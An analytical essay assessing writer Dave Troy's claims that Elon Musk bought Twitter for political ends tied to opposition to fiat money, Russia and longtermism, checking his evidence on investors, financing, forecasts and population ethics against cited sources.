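# Dave Troy on Elon Musk as a political actor, from the Twitter purchase to longtermism and government

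## Who Dave Troy is and how he argues

Dave Troy is an American technologist and writer in Baltimore who studies disinformation and political extremism. Since 2022 he has argued that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, bought Twitter (now X) for political rather than commercial reasons. Troy connects the purchase with a long-standing hostility to the dollar, with beliefs about humanity's far future that circulate among technology founders, and with the interests of Vladimir Putin's Russia. He writes about Twitter partly as a witness, and about the other subjects as a researcher with a particular theory of how ideas spread.

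### From Twitter maps to investigative writing

Troy began writing *The Wide Angle*, a column for the political periodical *The Washington Spectator*, in October 2022. In it, he describes a background in history and computer science and a business career that started in his teens. His best-known early work is Twittervision, a website that showed Twitter messages on a world map as people posted them. He built it on Twitter's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that lets outside programs read from Twitter and write to it. When New York's Museum of Modern Art included Twittervision in an exhibition, Twitter (2008) congratulated him.

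In *Without Sky*, a late 2024 essay in America 2.0, Troy wrote that he was the first person to use Twitter's API, in 2007, and that he got to know Jack Dorsey and the other founders. His claim to be first is wrong as stated. Twitter (2006) announced the API on its blog on 20 September 2006, and within eight days it was praising outsiders who had used it, one to link Apple's chat program to Twitter and another to send subscribers three quotations a day. A developer named Patrick had put Twitter messages on a Google map even before the release. By September 2007, co-founder Biz Stone counted 200 applications, according to MacManus's *Twitter in 2007*. Troy may have meant something narrower. The error is small and matters mainly as a reason to check his recollections against any available documents.

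The Twitter Vote Report of 2008 is better documented. Allison Fine and Nancy Scola, two writers on technology and politics, proposed that voters use Twitter to report conditions at polling places, and volunteers built the system in less than a month. Voters tagged their messages with a postcode and a code for the problem, such as a long wait. They could also phone, text or use an iPhone application. Keim and Clark (2009) counted more than 12,545 submissions and credited Troy and Andrew Turner with the maps and the technical infrastructure. In BetaNews' *Twitter vote-monitoring effort mainly sound and fury* (2008), the doctoral student Bob Conrad called the data "a mess", partly because of trolls and loose methodology. This is a common risk with maps based on social media data, because the messages can vary widely in quality.

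Troy says he turned to researching threats to democracy in about 2017. His long article *Paranoia on Parade* (2022) traced nearly a century of movements that he sees as behind the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, and it led to the column. He also hosts the podcast *Dave Troy Presents* and runs the newsletter *America 2.0*, which was still appearing in May 2026. According to the newsletter's site, subscribers pay for it and Troy is its owner, publisher and editor. He therefore answers to no advertiser or investor, and he edits his own work.

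This career gives Troy authority on Twitter's early history, since he watched the company as an outside developer while it was still a side project. His account of how Dorsey came to prefer an open protocol to a company also fits the one MacManus gives. But knowing the founders in 2007 does not give him knowledge of the 2022 negotiations. On Russia, monetary economics and moral philosophy, Troy depends on specialists and sometimes makes claims that go well beyond theirs. In his first column, he cites a RAND report and a book by the Russia scholar Marlene Laruelle to show that the noosphere, a supposed planetary mind, is a familiar idea in Russia. Troy himself adds the claim that Putin is pursuing the idea as a strategy.

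### The vocabulary

Troy's writing on Musk uses terms from several fields. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future, which could hold vast numbers of people, is a key moral priority of our time. It developed largely within *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources, though many effective altruists work on present-day poverty or animal welfare instead. *Pronatalism* is the view that people should have more children, usually based on the belief that falling birth rates are a danger.

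*Fiat money*, such as today's dollar, is money that its issuer does not redeem for gold or another commodity. *Neoreaction* is the anti-democratic view that states should be run like companies under a chief executive. Its best-known writer is the programmer Curtis Yarvin. A *network state*, as proposed by the investor Balaji Srinivasan, is an online community that acquires territory and seeks recognition as a state. The *tech right*, the loosest of these terms, covers the technology founders and investors who moved openly to the American right in the 2020s. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

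### How he builds an argument

Troy explained his approach at length in *The Home Front with Reed Galen* (2025), a podcast interview with a co-founder of the anti-Trump group the Lincoln Project. He starts from a grievance with a specific date, and his central case is the anger of wealthy Americans at Franklin Roosevelt's break with gold in 1933. He argues that worldviews are "irreducible" and persist, attracting new adherents in each generation as earlier ones die. In his view, someone with a grievance in 1933 and someone with the same grievance in 1955 are therefore part of the same story.

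Troy traces organisations and acquaintances to show how the worldview passes from one decade to the next. In the interview he links the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, to the anti-communist John Birch Society and then to the Council for National Policy, a conservative network founded in 1981. He adds that this council, "for the most part", planned and executed the events of January 6th. A reader can check most of these links in membership lists and biographies, but the claim about January 6th needs different evidence, because an organisation's ancestry doesn't show what its members did on a particular day. The House committee that investigated the attack named Donald Trump himself as its central cause.

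Troy argues that a shared grievance brings groups together. He told Galen that Russia, China and the American conservative right all resent fiat currency, and so they "have found each other" and work towards a common goal. When people wonder how admirers of Ronald Reagan could line up with Moscow, he replies that Russia consists of factions. He thinks Putin's network inherited its outlook from the White Russians who fought the communists, so American conservatives can share that outlook without contradicting their past.

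Although their beliefs differ on the surface, Troy places venture capitalists and evangelicals in one alignment because he sees in both an expectation that everything will soon change. Some Christians await the Second Coming, and some technologists await the singularity, a point at which technology would transform human life beyond recognition. Troy thinks this expectation gives people a reason to abandon the old rules, including the rule of law, and to treat anyone who urges caution as an enemy.

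Troy said in the interview that people mostly reflect their social networks, and that much of what passes for belief is what a person's group says it thinks. This explains why he focuses so much on who knows whom. It also makes it harder to infer Musk's motives from his statements, because he may be repeating what his circle says without acting on it. Troy could reply that a few people are committed to an idea while many others repeat it. That seems plausible, but he would then need to show that Musk is one of the committed few.

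### The objection, and Troy's reply

People can share an idea, and even know each other well, without acting together. They may share an idea because they read the same books, faced the same conditions or copied each other in public. To establish coordination, a researcher needs messages, payments, a joint plan, or a person who acts against their own interest at someone else's request.

Troy does not always wait for evidence of a connection before asserting one. In October 2022 he called Musk "a proxy voice for the Kremlin" because Musk had urged Ukraine to compromise. Musk's proposals did overlap with Russian positions, but that does not establish who, if anyone, prompted them, and SpaceX was then running the Starlink satellite service on which Ukraine's army relied. A month later, in another *Wide Angle* column (2022), Troy wrote that he had been watching the crash in cryptocurrency, Russia's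 surrender of Kherson, Musk's troubles at Twitter and the Democrats' good midterm results as "a single networked phenomenon". Each of these has a sufficient cause of its own. For example, the crypto exchange FTX had just collapsed after misusing its customers' deposits, and Ukrainian forces had made Kherson very hard for Russia to hold.

Troy's arguments sometimes depend on how he classifies things. He told Galen that the crypto industry had put about $200 million into the 2024 elections and Musk another $250 million, and that he counts them in "the same bucket". Together they come to about $450 million, nearly four times the $120 million he gives for big oil. Without Musk's money, the crypto total is less than twice the oil figure. Musk's money went to a presidential campaign, and Troy gave no reason in the interview for treating it as crypto money.

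His essay on Bluesky, a rival to X, shows the method at its best and its worst. The strong part is an argument about incentives that doesn't depend on hidden ties. Bluesky had growing costs and no proven source of revenue, and a partner at the crypto investment firm Blockchain Capital had just joined its board, so Troy warned that investors might capture it. He then traces the connections of one of the firm's co-founders, Brock Pierce, to the political strategist Steve Bannon and others, although Bluesky's chief executive told him that Pierce had never been involved in the company. To his credit, Troy printed the denial. He also noted that Musk had not mentioned Bluesky and wrote that it was "as if he has a plan in mind" to use it, before conceding that nobody knew. This reasoning is hard to test, because if silence can count as a sign of a plan, almost anything Musk did could count as one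 too.

In *Understanding the Tech Right*, the political writer Richard Hanania offers a rival account of why these views cluster. He writes sympathetically about much the same people and finds the same enthusiasm for Bitcoin as an escape from fiat currency and the same worry about birth rates, but he explains the cluster by selection and shared experience. He argues that the software business attracted independent-minded men because it had few regulations and little bureaucracy, and that progressive politics, disorder in San Francisco and the Covid lockdowns then pushed many of them to the right. His evidence is impressionistic, drawn from acquaintances, reading and a poll of subscribers. But his explanation does not depend on a common plan, so anyone who infers coordination from the cluster has to rule it out first. Hanania also reports that members of this group play down their disagreements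 with conservatives once they identify with that side, which is close to what Troy says about people and their social networks.

Troy replies that much of his work derives from "empirical network analysis" and that he lets the evidence lead him to the story. He has real experience with network analysis, which can establish who follows, funds or employs whom, but not, by itself, what passes between them. He also rejects the idea of one master plot. He told Galen that Democrats overestimate how united Republicans are and that anyone who studies the networks will find clear splits. On this reading he is describing a convergence of factions, which is much easier to defend than a conspiracy. But he also uses "proxy" and "working towards a common goal", which describe something stronger than convergence.

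In his other defence, made in posts of August 2022, Troy urged people to stay open to new information and not to discount esoteric beliefs. He has a point, because powerful people do sometimes act on ideas that outsiders find absurd, and a reporter who finds an idea silly may never ask who is paying for it. That same month he gave more than an hour and a half of his podcast to *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022), about a philosophy most people had never heard of, according to the episode's description. Openness is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't replace findings, and it has to extend to evidence against the thesis. The notion of an irreducible worldview makes such evidence hard to find, because if a worldview never disappears, a revival confirms the theory and a quiet decade does not count against it. Documents can settle only Troy's narrower claims, about a particular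 purchase, payment or motive.

### Musk's political steps, 2022 to 2026

- **April 2022:** Musk offered to buy Twitter, and its board accepted within two weeks.
- **October 2022:** He completed the purchase, for about $44 billion, after trying to withdraw during the summer.
- **July 2024:** He endorsed Trump for president. His spending on that campaign came to more than $250 million, according to de Guzman (2026), in *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again*.
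- **January to May 2025:** He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in Trump's new administration.
- **June 2025:** He broke with Trump in public, having called the president's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination".
- **October 2026:** The two had reconciled, and Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) followed within days.
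- **November 2026:** Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and Musk distanced himself from Trump's movement.

Musk spent more in the last campaign than any other donor has in one election cycle. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) put his giving at $445.6 million up to 14 October, while *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a total of $474 million. More than $200 million went into the Texas Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won. "I'm not MAGA," Musk told the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on 18 November. He said he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and considered himself ideologically moderate. Democrats have promised subpoenas over his time at DOGE (Mesa, 2026, *How the blue wave could hand Elon Musk major wins*). By early December, the *Daily Beast* was describing his relationship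 with Trump as frayed again.

A theory of worldviews that last for generations does not easily explain why Musk endorsed Trump, broke with him, came back and then disowned the label, all in about 28 months. It may help explain where Musk found his ideas, but when he acted on them probably depended more on immediate causes. His purchase of Twitter is the first place to look for them.

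## Why Musk bought Twitter: Troy's argument about money and control

Eleven days after Musk took over Twitter, the British outlet *Byline Times* published Troy's fullest explanation of the purchase, *Musk's Twitter Buy Makes No Sense*. Troy argues that the deal looks irrational as business and then looks for a goal that would make it rational. His argument has three premises:

1. Twitter was not worth $44 billion as a business, and Musk would struggle to make the payments on its debt.
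2. The biggest investors in the deal all have an interest in displacing the US dollar.
3. A buyer who expects the dollar to fall has little reason to care about a price in dollars, especially if the purchase could help bring the fall about.

Troy concludes that Musk is "perhaps" an ideologue who wants to drag the world out of fiat money and into a new economy. Later in the article he drops the "perhaps" and writes that Musk, Putin and their collaborators intend exactly this. He says he was confident the deal would go through because a new financial regime would be "infinitely valuable" to them, so "any price is worth the cost".

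### Twitter as a business

Troy was right that $44 billion was a high price, but he gives Twitter's 2021 revenue as $3.7 billion, which was the figure for 2020. In 2021 the company took in about $5.1 billion. In *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus* (2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff put the price at more than eight times 2021 revenue. On Troy's figure it would be nearly twelve times. Eight times revenue was still a lot to pay while technology shares were falling. Axios' *Elon Musk raises $7 billion in new funding for Twitter buyout* (2022) noted that private equity firms such as Thoma Bravo had looked at the deal and stayed out, probably because they could not see how Twitter would generate much cash once it had to service the new debt.

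The business then got worse. According to Mudge (2024), in *What X's alleged ties to Russian oligarchs mean for Musk*, revenue fell from $4.4 billion in 2022 to $3.4 billion in 2023, and the banks that had lent for the takeover could not find buyers for the debt. Troy had also predicted that paid verification would bring in $100 million a year at best. Techdirt's *Twitter's Pre-Musk Plans Mirrored Elon's Vision*, a review of Kate Conger and Ryan Mac's book *Character Limit*, put the actual income at a few million dollars a quarter. (The reviewer sits on the board of Bluesky, a competitor.)

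But people often overpay because they are too optimistic. The same review describes Musk as sure that he could double advertising revenue within a few years and persuade millions of users to pay for verification. So he had a business case, even if it was a bad one. And at least one large shareholder, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, initially rejected the offer as too low. He said in April 2022 that it did not come close to Twitter's "intrinsic value".

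### The investors

Troy names Musk, Alwaleed, Qatar and Dorsey as the biggest investors and finds it peculiar that all of them want to displace the dollar. The peculiarity comes largely from his choice of names. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Secures $7.1 Billion in New Financing for Twitter* (2022) listed the commitments that Musk had disclosed in a filing that May. The seven largest were:

| Investor | Commitment | Does Troy name it? |
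| --- | --- | --- |
| Alwaleed bin Talal | $1.9 billion, in existing shares | Yes |
| Larry Ellison's trust | $1 billion | No |
| Sequoia Capital | $800 million | No |
| VyCapital | $700 million | No |
| Binance | $500 million | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $400 million | No |
| Qatar Holding | $375 million | Yes |

Dorsey belongs near the top of any such list. He was still negotiating in May, but he owned about 2.4% of Twitter. Musk (2022) put Twitter's total at about 800.6 million shares in *Schedule 13D*, the disclosure he filed as a large shareholder. At the offer price of $54.20, Dorsey's stake was therefore worth roughly $1 billion. Qatar put in less than 1% of the purchase price, and five investors whom Troy leaves out put in more than Qatar did.

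Several of the omitted investors are hard to fit into a campaign against the dollar. Fidelity and Brookfield manage other people's savings, much of them in dollars. Sequoia said it invested because it had watched Musk build companies for two decades and saw room for new products at Twitter, which is an ordinary reason for a venture capital firm. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have shown some interest in trading in other currencies, as Troy says, but they peg their own currencies to the dollar and would suffer if it collapsed.

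Two of the omitted names would have supported Troy's argument. Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange, and Andreessen Horowitz runs some of the largest crypto funds. But the May list did not include Founders Fund, the firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, even though it had backed many of Musk's earlier ventures. Troy names Thiel as one of the people who have tried for decades to replace the dollar.

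A court unsealed the full list of about 100 shareholders in August 2024, after the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for it. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Drew Capital From Silicon Valley Elites, Global Funds* (2024) highlighted Bill Ackman's hedge fund, Pershing Square. The closest link to Russia was the venture firm 8VC, which employed the sons of two Russian businessmen under Western sanctions. Mudge found no evidence that the fathers had financial ties to the firm.

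### From gold to PayPal

Troy bases his case for a motive more on history than on the shareholder list. In the Galen interview, he called Roosevelt's gold policy the "big bang" of the reaction against the New Deal. In April 1933, Executive Order 6102 required Americans to hand over most of their gold to the Federal Reserve in exchange for dollars. Troy argues that rich industrialists had seen their control of gold as a limit on government, which could not spend what it did not have. Richard Nixon ended the last official link between the dollar and gold in 1971, and the inflation of that decade renewed the grievance.

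In the *Byline Times* article, Troy illustrates the grievance with the Business Plot, an alleged plan by wealthy men in 1933 and 1934 to overthrow Roosevelt. He quotes Robert Sterling Clark, an heir to the Singer sewing machine fortune, as saying he had $30 million and would spend half of it to save the other half. The quotation comes from Smedley Butler, a retired Marine general who told a congressional committee in 1934 that the plotters had tried to recruit him. The committee accepted the core of his account, but nobody stood trial, and historians still disagree about how far the plan got beyond talk.

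Even if the story is true, it is an awkward precedent for Musk. Clark feared that his dollars would lose their value, and Roosevelt did cut the dollar's value in gold by about 41% in January 1934. Clark wanted a strong dollar, whereas Musk, in Troy's account, wants a weak one. Both men could still dislike governments that create money at will, which is probably what Troy has in mind, but their financial interests would be opposite. Clark was also willing to spend only half his fortune to save the rest, which is far less than "any price".

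Troy finds a more direct link in PayPal. He quotes David Sacks, its former chief operating officer, as saying in 2017 that Bitcoin was fulfilling PayPal's original vision of a "new world currency". Luke Nosek, a co-founder, said in 2019 that the company had first set out to create a global currency free from interference by banks and governments. In practice, PayPal made its money by moving dollars. The statements are good evidence about Sacks and Nosek but weaker evidence about Musk, who came to PayPal through a merger with X.com, his own online bank, and whose colleagues removed him as chief executive within months.

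Musk's own words are better evidence. In April 2022 he texted about a social network on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that underlies Bitcoin, where users would make a tiny payment to post. He wanted the fee mainly to deter spam, and by the end of the month he had decided that the technology wouldn't work for this. In July 2025, when someone asked whether his proposed new political party would embrace Bitcoin, he replied, "Fiat is hopeless, so yes." That reply supports Troy's view that Musk is hostile to fiat money, but Troy lacks evidence that this hostility led Musk to buy Twitter.

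### What a falling dollar would have saved

Troy compares the purchase to a mortgage, which gets cheaper in real terms as prices rise. The comparison holds only for borrowed money. By May 2022 Musk had lined up $27.25 billion in equity and a $6.25 billion loan against his Tesla shares, and he later replaced that loan with more equity. Banks lent another $13 billion, which Twitter would repay. Axios once corrected the $13 billion figure to $6.25 billion, apparently confusing the two loans, since without the $13 billion the financing would have fallen more than $10 billion short of the price.

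Inflation could reduce the real cost of repaying only the borrowed part of the $44 billion, about $13 billion. If the dollar lost half its purchasing power before the loan came due, repaying it would cost $6.5 billion in 2022 money, a saving of about 15% of the purchase price. If the dollar became completely worthless, the saving would be $13 billion, or just under 30%. The other $31 billion was spent in October 2022, so later inflation could not reduce its cost. Lenders also charge interest that allows for the inflation they expect, so borrowers gain only when inflation exceeds their forecast. A homeowner who borrows 90% of the price at a fixed rate for thirty years is much better placed to profit from inflation than Musk was.

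Someone who expects a currency to collapse has a reason to get rid of it, even on poor terms. But most of Musk's wealth was in company shares, and he sold more than $8.5 billion of Tesla stock to help pay for Twitter. Tesla shares are a claim on factories and future sales, so they already offered some protection against a falling dollar. Tesla also sold about three quarters of its bitcoin for dollars in the second quarter of 2022. Musk said the company wanted cash during China's Covid lockdowns, which was a sensible reason, but someone who expected the dollar to collapse would be unlikely to make that trade.

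Troy also suggests that Twitter could help weaken the dollar. He describes an "everything app" that handles payments, and media channels that prepare people for a different world. He doesn't explain how either would lower the dollar's value, which depends mostly on interest rates, trade and foreign demand for American assets.

### The attempt to withdraw

Twitter's board accepted Musk's offer on 25 April 2022, as The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026) recounts. On 13 May he posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until Twitter showed that fake and spam accounts had not overrun the platform. The shares fell 9.7% that day, to $40.72. In July, after he tried to pull out, Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase, and the shares fell as low as $32.52. He gave in that October and paid the original price of $54.20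 a share. Poritz and Feeley (2026) report in *Musk misled Twitter investors before 2022 buyout, jury says* that he testified he agreed to that price only because he believed the Delaware judge was biased against him.

Investors who had sold their shares during those months also sued, arguing that Musk had talked the price down so that he could renegotiate or back out of the deal. On 20 March 2026 a San Francisco jury found him liable for two tweets. It cleared him over a podcast statement and rejected the claim that he had schemed to mislead investors, according to OPB's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026). In July the judge upheld the verdict on the 13 May tweet but threw out the finding on the 17 May tweet because the market had not reacted to it (Reuters' *US judge rejects Elon Musk's bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict* (2026)). Musk appealed on 23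 November, arguing that nothing linked the fall in the share price to any falsehood in his post. A shareholders' lawyer estimated that he might owe $2.6 billion plus interest if he loses (Reuters' *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026)).

Both sides' accounts indicate that price mattered to Musk. The shareholders accused him of trying to lower it, and his own lawyer told the jury that "of course" people discussed a renegotiation once the question of fake accounts came up. According to *Character Limit*, he was still haggling on the last day, when he arrived at the closing $400 million short and demanded that Twitter make up the difference. An ideologue may bargain too, but he would not spend months trying to leave a deal he thought worth any price. Troy correctly predicted that the deal would close, but a signed contract and a lawsuit explain why it did,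 and his article leaves out the whole dispute.

### Other explanations

Impulse may explain the terms Musk accepted better than it explains his interest in Twitter. He had been buying shares since January 2022 and held 9.1% of the company by April. Still, the timing gives some support to the simple account that he bought on impulse and then could not get out. On 24 March, three weeks before the offer, he answered a text urging him to buy Twitter with "Maybe buy it and change it to properly support free speech". Gizmodo published this message and many others from the Delaware case.

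The text also supports the reason Musk gave in public, quoted in the Daily Maverick, that free speech is "essential to a functioning democracy". He wrote it privately, before he had shareholders or regulators to persuade, so it deserves more weight than a press statement. His later conduct fits the principle less well. Slobodian and Tarnoff report that he had engineers boost the reach of his own posts and gave priority to paying users, many of them his supporters.

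Slobodian and Tarnoff argue that Musk wanted to take an influential network away from the left. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the far left had used Twitter as an "information weapon" to spread "a mind virus", and he cited the suspension of Trump's account and the blocking of stories about Hunter Biden's laptop. He gave these explanations after the purchase, when he had reason to make an expensive decision sound purposeful. Still, they match what he did as owner, when he restored hundreds of banned far-right accounts and replaced the old verification system. Slobodian and Tarnoff agree with Troy that the deal made little financial sense and that Musk wanted something other than profit, but they don't rely on Troy's argument about the dollar. A political motive for wanting Twitter and a contract that forced him to pay for it together explain the main facts, including his attempt to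 back out over the summer.

### Dorsey and Bluesky

On 29 October 2022, Troy published a Medium post titled *No, Elon and Jack are not "competitors." They're collaborating.* He had good grounds for saying this about the takeover itself. Jack Dorsey had asked Musk on stage in 2020, half joking, whether he wanted to run Twitter, according to Brustein's *Cracks in the Foundation* (2022). In private messages two years later, Dorsey told Musk that the service should be an open-source protocol funded by a foundation, and that he had wanted Musk on the board (Coinspeaker, *Archived Text Messages Show Jack Dorsey Telling Musk Twitter Should Be Signal*, 2022). After the board accepted Musk's offer, Dorsey called him "the singular solution I trust"; he also complained that the board had always been "the dysfunction of the company" (Fortune, 2022). Dorsey then kept his shares.

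But the collaboration did not produce the protocol. Twitter had been funding Bluesky to develop one, and Musk ended Twitter's support for the project as soon as he took over. In April 2023, when a Bluesky user asked whether Musk had proved the best steward for Twitter, Dorsey answered no. He added that Musk had not acted well after realising that his timing was bad, that the board should not have forced the sale, and that "it all went south". Dorsey later warmed to the platform again and, by Troy's account, had hailed X as a "freedom platform" by late 2024. The two men seem more like people who agreed on some things and whose interests then diverged than allies with a settled plan for the world's money, though such allies might also quarrel in public.

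Troy returns to the dollar in his 2024 warning about Bluesky in America 2.0, where he writes that the "crypto investors" who fund Bluesky "want to destroy the Federal Reserve and the dollar". His evidence supports a much milder claim. Bart Stephens, a co-founder of Blockchain Capital, had complained that the Biden administration was hostile to crypto and had talked of moving business abroad. The firm's most significant investment may be the exchange Coinbase, which earns a good part of its income from a digital token tied to the dollar.

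Troy is more careful in the end notes. He notes that Kirill Dorofeev, a Moscow entrepreneur who used an actor's photograph as his profile picture, had claimed to be a managing director of Blockchain Capital, but he treats the claim as unconfirmed. Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, told Troy she had never heard of Dorofeev. Troy also accepts the firm's statement that it had cut ties with its co-founder Brock Pierce, and asks only whether Pierce still held a stake in any of its funds. Bluesky had promised not to "hyperfinancialize" its service with tokens and crypto trading, but its refusal to name its majority shareholder is a better reason for concern than anything about Dorofeev.

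### The forecasts

In November 2022 Troy called an American default in January "an increasingly likely possibility". The government reached its borrowing limit in January 2023 but did not default. The Treasury used accounting measures to keep paying its bills until Congress suspended the limit that June.

The dollar has not collapsed either, though it lost about a tenth of its value against other major currencies in the first half of 2025, largely because of worries about tariffs and government debt. Troy expected Putin to organise the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others) around currencies backed by assets such as metals. Their October 2024 summit in Russia ended without a common currency. A month later Trump, whom Musk had just helped to elect, threatened them with 100% tariffs if they tried to replace the dollar.

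Troy's emphasis on crypto and the PayPal circle has held up better. In March 2025 Trump ordered a national bitcoin reserve, and Sacks, by then his adviser on AI and crypto, promoted it. Few people in 2022 would have predicted that. But the government stocked the reserve with bitcoin it had already seized, and the order did not change the dollar's role.

Stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency, are evidence against a plan to destroy the dollar. A US law of July 2025 requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold a dollar's worth of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every token, so each new token adds to demand for dollar assets. Troy reported in 2024 that Howard Lutnick, soon to be Trump's commerce secretary, had managed more than $100 billion in assets for Tether, the largest issuer. Tether's business depends on the dollar's survival. In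 the Galen interview, Troy said that the crypto industry wants "consolidation of power ultimately above all else". That claim is more defensible than the claim that there is a plan to destroy the dollar, because private companies can gain power over payments while still using dollars.

The "everything app" has followed a similar course. In January 2025, X announced a payments partnership with Visa, which handles payments in ordinary currency. Troy had also suggested in 2024 that Musk's creditors might end up owning the site, but Musk's AI company xAI bought X in March 2025 at a valuation of $45 billion, including its debt. X later became part of SpaceX. Because Musk controlled both sides of the 2025 sale, the price is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

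Troy predicted that Musk would experiment with voting, and he feared that votes on the platform would come to rival elected governments. Musk began holding votes within weeks. In November 2022 he polled users on whether to restore Trump's account, and he followed the result. In December he asked whether he should step down as head of Twitter, and 57.5% said yes. He appointed a new chief executive the following year but kept control of the company, so this vote had much less power than Troy had feared.

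## Longtermism, pronatalism and AI risk in Troy's account of Musk

Troy attributes the Twitter purchase to Musk's beliefs about humanity's far future as well as to money. He began examining those beliefs in August 2022, in a podcast episode with the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic. His notes for the episode list topics from effective altruism to seasteading, the building of settlements at sea. In October he posted a Twitter thread on Musk and longtermism. *Thursday Reads* (2022), a post on the blog Sky Dancing, recommended the thread and summarized its main claim, that Musk wanted to control Twitter as a "public square" because of this philosophy. The blogger was unsure how the philosophy related to Twitter or free speech.

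Troy set out the beliefs at greatest length in 2023, in his *Washington Spectator* column *Understanding TESCREAL*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Future people matter morally, and there could be enormous numbers of them.
2. A future with more minds is better than a future with fewer.
3. Births, space settlement and machine minds therefore take priority over most present problems.
4. Anyone who gets in the way harms billions of people who might have lived.

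Troy concludes that people who think this way have an authoritarian mindset in which the ends justify the means.

### What longtermists accept

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, wrote in the *New York Times* in August 2022, "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." He added that we can make their lives better. But this doesn't imply that anyone should create more people. For example, someone who prevents a lasting dictatorship improves the lives of people who were going to exist anyway.

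Troy needs a claim from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, to get from there to "more minds are better". The *total view* values a population by the sum of everyone's well-being, so doubling the number of people is as good as doubling their average well-being. A notorious consequence is that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill takes the total view seriously and argues that an extra happy life makes the world better, though he is unsure which theory is right. Troy describes one influential strand of longtermism fairly, but a person can be a longtermist without holding that view.

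Critics worry about longtermism because its arithmetic can make almost any present sacrifice look small. In 2013 Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, assumed that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 100 million lives.

Even so, most longtermists draw different priorities from such sums than the ones Troy lists. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a million from an asteroid or comet. A city on Mars would be useful after an asteroid strike, but it offers much less protection against a hostile AI. Some longtermists hope for vast numbers of digital minds, but few conclude that anyone should hurry to build them.

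The last step is the weakest. On the total view, a person who never comes to exist is not a victim, because there is nobody to harm; the world just contains less good. MacAskill also warns in his book that naive calculations used to justify harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. Troy could fairly reply that this warning didn't restrain Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder and effective altruist whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Large imagined benefits probably do make wrongdoing easier to rationalise. But that shows a danger in the philosophy, whereas Troy presents its followers as believing in authoritarianism.

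### Musk's own version

Troy presents Musk's pronatalism as an outgrowth of longtermism. The two overlap, since MacAskill also worries about falling birth rates. He fears that fewer people would mean fewer researchers, and that technological progress could stall and leave humanity exposed to dangers it cannot yet manage. He treats having children as a personal choice and opposes restrictions on contraception or abortion.

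Musk's concern is more immediate and more political. He has called low birth rates a bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. Cuenca and Caro (2024), in *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, describe him as encouraging people, especially elites, to have many children, and trace the links he formed over the issue with Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary and Giorgia Meloni's in Italy. These alliances are with nationalists concerned about particular populations, which the total view gives no reason to favour over others.

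Musk's forecasts also make it hard to explain his pronatalism as a wish for more minds. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and that humans would eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence. If he is right, a higher birth rate would barely change the total amount of intelligence. Musk may, like most people, hold beliefs that he has never reconciled.

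Troy's description fits Musk better than MacAskill, though, on the subject of minds in general. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a dangerous AI wouldn't follow people to Mars, Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that "the important thing is consciousness". He wanted to maximise the "light cone of consciousness and intelligence" (a light cone is the region of space and time that signals from here could ever reach). He added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people "along for the ride", but he didn't expect them to be in charge. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive" as long as the AIs are conscious. Mowshowitz puts this more harshly than Musk did, but Musk's remarks suggest a similar order of priorities.

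Musk did not get his interest in Mars from longtermism, since he founded SpaceX in 2002, about fifteen years before MacAskill and his colleagues settled on the word. He has also joked about the timescale. In a 2025 television interview that Deccan Herald reported, he told the host, "We have several hundred million years, so don't hold your breath", after explaining that the expanding sun would eventually incinerate the Earth.

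### Did longtermism lead to the purchase?

Musk's best-known endorsement of longtermism came in August 2022, when he posted that MacAskill's book was "a close match for my philosophy". By then he was trying to get out of his contract to buy Twitter. The post is good evidence that he liked the ideas, but it doesn't show why he had wanted the company.

MacAskill's private messages to Musk are closer in time. In March 2022 MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had "for a while been potentially interested" in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money", and MacAskill vouched for him partly by citing his dedication to humanity's long-term future. So a leading longtermist did try to bring longtermist money into the deal. But MacAskill approached Musk, who was already buying shares, and Musk's questions were mostly about the money.

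MacAskill later explained that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter was a good investment that would give him more to donate, and hoped a blockchain could help with content moderation. MacAskill had no strong view on either point and wanted to let Bankman-Fried and Musk talk. He kept in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his fortune, which would have been more than $100 billion. This explanation is plausible, although the phrase "making it better for the world" in the original message suggests a larger purpose than an investment.

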